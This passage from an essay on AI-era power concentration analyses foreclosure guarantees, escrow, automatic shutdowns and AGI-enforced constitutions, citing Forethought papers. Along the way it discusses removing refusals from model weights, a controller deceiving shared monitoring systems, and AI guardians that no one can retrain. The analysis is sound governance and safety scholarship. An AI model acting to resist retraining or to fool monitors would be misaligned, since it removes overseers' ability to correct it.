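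Some early agreements also settle questions that deferral is meant to leave open. In the paper's example, one of two people cares far more about having resources if objective moral facts exist. They agree that she will receive some of his wealth if a trusted AI later concludes that such facts exist, and that he will receive some of hers if it concludes otherwise. Both may like the terms, but they would be staking influence over the future before they had thought very hard about it. The summary therefore recommends that people demonstrate they understand what they are signing, stake only a limited share of future resources, and have a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived from the start.

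Dividing resources between two great powers would not fulfil a promise to consult humanity either. It would keep more than one centre of power, so a dissatisfied person might at least have somewhere else to go, but everyone outside the two governments would depend on what those governments chose to share.

### Removing the option to break a promise

The bargains above need someone who can punish a breach. Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which make a breach impossible or at least extremely difficult. These are the nearest equivalent to Ulysses's rope. They matter most when the controller has become so strong that nobody can impose a large enough loss on it to deter a breach.

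A state could offer such a guarantee by ensuring that its AI systems lacked dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design weapons that would overwhelm another country's defences. Alternatively, it could ensure that systems with those abilities reliably refused to use them for conquest, even when their operator gave the order. Developers cannot yet ensure either with confidence, because dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress, and users regularly find ways to make AI systems do things their developers tried to prevent.

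Even a perfect guarantee would help only if rivals believed it. They would have to check the systems they knew about and make sure there were no secret ones, perhaps by tracking most of the country's computing power. They would have to repeat the checks, because anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse. A harmless model might also help invent something that people could use as a weapon without further help from the AI.

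A controller could also keep a guarantee in one system and use that system to build a successor without it. Patell and Guest suggest that each generation might refuse to help build the next unless the new one carried the same guarantee. If that worked, the guarantee could last through many generations of AI. But developers need to be able to change an AI's goals when they discover a dangerous mistake, and this design would deliberately make changes harder, so it could also preserve a bad rule.

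*Active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, would foreclose fewer options. Rivals would have to trust the sensors, make sure nobody had tampered with them, and know that ordinary weapons did not make up most of the arsenal. The owner might also fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that disables itself on entering a certain country's airspace, would be easier to check because the missile only needs to detect its own location.

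The same paper describes two ways of making punishment less dependent on rivals' strength. In an escrow arrangement, the United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. To prevent that, the United States would have to attack the host at the same time as its intended victim. But the stake would have to grow with American power, or the arrangement would suffer from the power-shift problem. In the other arrangement, important assets would shut down automatically if a first strike were detected. For example, military data centres might lose power.

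The automatic version has a precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Once a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing their continued suspension, whereas a veto normally protects the accused state. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Although the sanctions returned automatically as a legal matter, governments still had to decide whether to stop trading with Iran. A power switch would not need their cooperation once it was installed, but somebody would have to stop its owner from bypassing it.

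### An AI to guard the constitution

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI systems could do the enforcing themselves. They think an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, staffed it with AGIs that shared those goals and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue that this would be feasible, without claiming that people would necessarily want to do it.

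Human institutions usually change because officials die, disagree or slowly come to want different things. Keeping and reloading copies of the original AGI, as MacAskill proposes, would prevent much of this change. Several copies could also judge important decisions separately and take a majority vote. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of judging wrongly, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 decisions with three copies and once in 100,000 with five.

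An AI enforcer would solve the problem of finding loyal enforcers, because it would not get tired, take bribes or expect a share of the proceeds. According to Finnveden and colleagues, rivals who disagree about values could design AI systems to enforce a compromise and give them enough military power to do so. MacAskill gives a fuller version of his argument for an AGI-enforced constitution in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he suggests that two countries could enforce a treaty this way. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty.

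The calculation above assumes that copies fail independently, but a person who retrained all of them at once would change every vote. The guardian replaces the human crew, but somebody may still have power over the guardian. If the controller can retrain it without anyone else's consent, the controller is again in the position of Hobbes's sovereign. If no one can retrain it, the guardian itself holds the final power, and mistakes in its instructions may last as long as it does.

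The founders could instead divide the power to retrain the guardian. Seven keyholders in different countries might each hold part of the authorisation, with any five able to approve a change and any three able to block it. Like other supermajority rules, this could be evaded by replacing keyholders or frightening those who would otherwise refuse. It also protects only the existing guardian. A controller with enough chips could build a second AI army that obeyed only them, so the guardian would need the ability to find and stop such projects from the beginning.

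Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that automating the enforcers also removes the soldiers and police who might have joined a revolt, whatever the institution is protecting. Anyone deciding whether to support such an enforcer would have to judge it by its instructions, because it would be too late to change sides once it was in place.

The designers of a guardian for the long reflection would want to prevent its values from drifting, but people also change their values for good reasons, and an outside observer cannot always tell drift from justified change. An institution determined enough to prevent drift might avoid troubling arguments, or even stop everyone else from studying them. Finnveden and colleagues mention halting progress in philosophy as an extreme way to keep an institution's goals stable, but this would defeat the purpose of a long reflection, which is to think carefully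 about ethics.

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that checks on the guardian, such as audits, appeals and the right to shut it down, depend on people being roughly as capable as those who govern them. A legislature can judge a central bank because its members can understand what the bank has done, at least with expert help. If a superintelligence governs people who can't follow its reasoning, these separate checks may all weaken together because they rely on the same ability to oversee it.

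The same reasoning applies to combining safeguards against a human controller whose AI is much better than anyone else's. If four independent checks each had a 50% chance of missing a breach, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time, but they would fail together if they all relied on one monitoring system that the controller had learned to deceive. Institutions should therefore each use a different AI system from a different supplier, though this might not be enough if the controller's own systems were far better than any of them.

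### What to entrench

A controller that has promised to defer moral questions would break that promise by ordering an AGI to enforce today's best theory of justice forever, even if the theory were excellent. The most natural things to entrench are a fair procedure, a wide distribution of power and the ability to correct mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that can change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

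But a procedure can affect the answer. MacAskill and Hadshar's fixed votes would prevent a country from gaining votes by multiplying its population, but they would also permanently favour the countries that were strong when the project began. If a member with a tenth of the coalition's people and a tenth of its votes later had only a hundredth of the people, each person in that country would have ten times the average voting power. The charter could allow for regular adjustments, but someone would then have to decide who counts towards each country's population.

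MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences people can design. A ruler could create millions of citizens who sincerely approved of him, then win honest elections without censoring the opposition. An entrenched right to vote would therefore protect very little without limits on creating such voters. Those limits are hard to write today because nobody knows whether these beings would be conscious or would deserve a vote. Excluding them all might protect existing people but leave most of the population without a vote.

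Power can be dispersed too widely or among the wrong people. Two governments that each controlled half the world's AI would guard against a single dictator, but they could agree to permanently exclude everyone else from power. If every member of a large council had a veto, any one of them could stop it from responding to an emergency or ending the interim arrangement. The aim should be to prevent any small group from taking irreversible actions on its own, which does not require everyone to approve every decision.

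The power to revise a constitution itself needs some protection from revision, and no one can know exactly how much in advance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution could become stable gradually. Its founders might first arrange for it to last a few decades, then extend it as they learned more and became surer of what they wanted. This suits the aim of deferring decisions better than an eternal constitution written in a hurry. The risk is that one of the founders' successors will be far stronger than the other members by the first renewal date. A few protections should therefore be lasting from the start, including the other members' access to advanced AI and their right to inspect the strongest member's systems, because without these they could not bargain at renewal.

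### Agreeing before anyone has won

In Forethought's example, a rival might get more than 9,000 units in an even contest but could hope for only about 900 once the leader was 99% sure of winning. The numbers are invented, but the leader's incentives would probably change in this direction. People who do not know whether they will win also have a reason to choose rules that treat the loser decently. Once they know, the winner will want to revise those rules. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, people with temporary leverage had to obtain institutions before the elite recovered its strength.

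Agreeing early also has drawbacks. The parties understand less about the technology, their monitoring tools are untested, and a bad rule may outlast the mistake that produced it. These are good reasons to avoid early deals that permanently settle the long-term future, but weaker reasons to delay inspections, limits on retraining or a second government's access to the best systems. If those arrangements prove too strict, the parties can agree to relax them, but a party that has lost its power cannot easily insist on them.

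The time available may also be shorter than it looks, because building an enforcer takes longer than signing an agreement. Inspectors need training, data centres need hardware that outsiders can check, and governments have to learn from experience whether the other side responds honestly to complaints. If governments start while several developers are still closely matched, each developer can accept limits partly to protect itself in case another one wins. A developer certain of winning doesn't need that protection, and the others have little to offer it in exchange for accepting limits.
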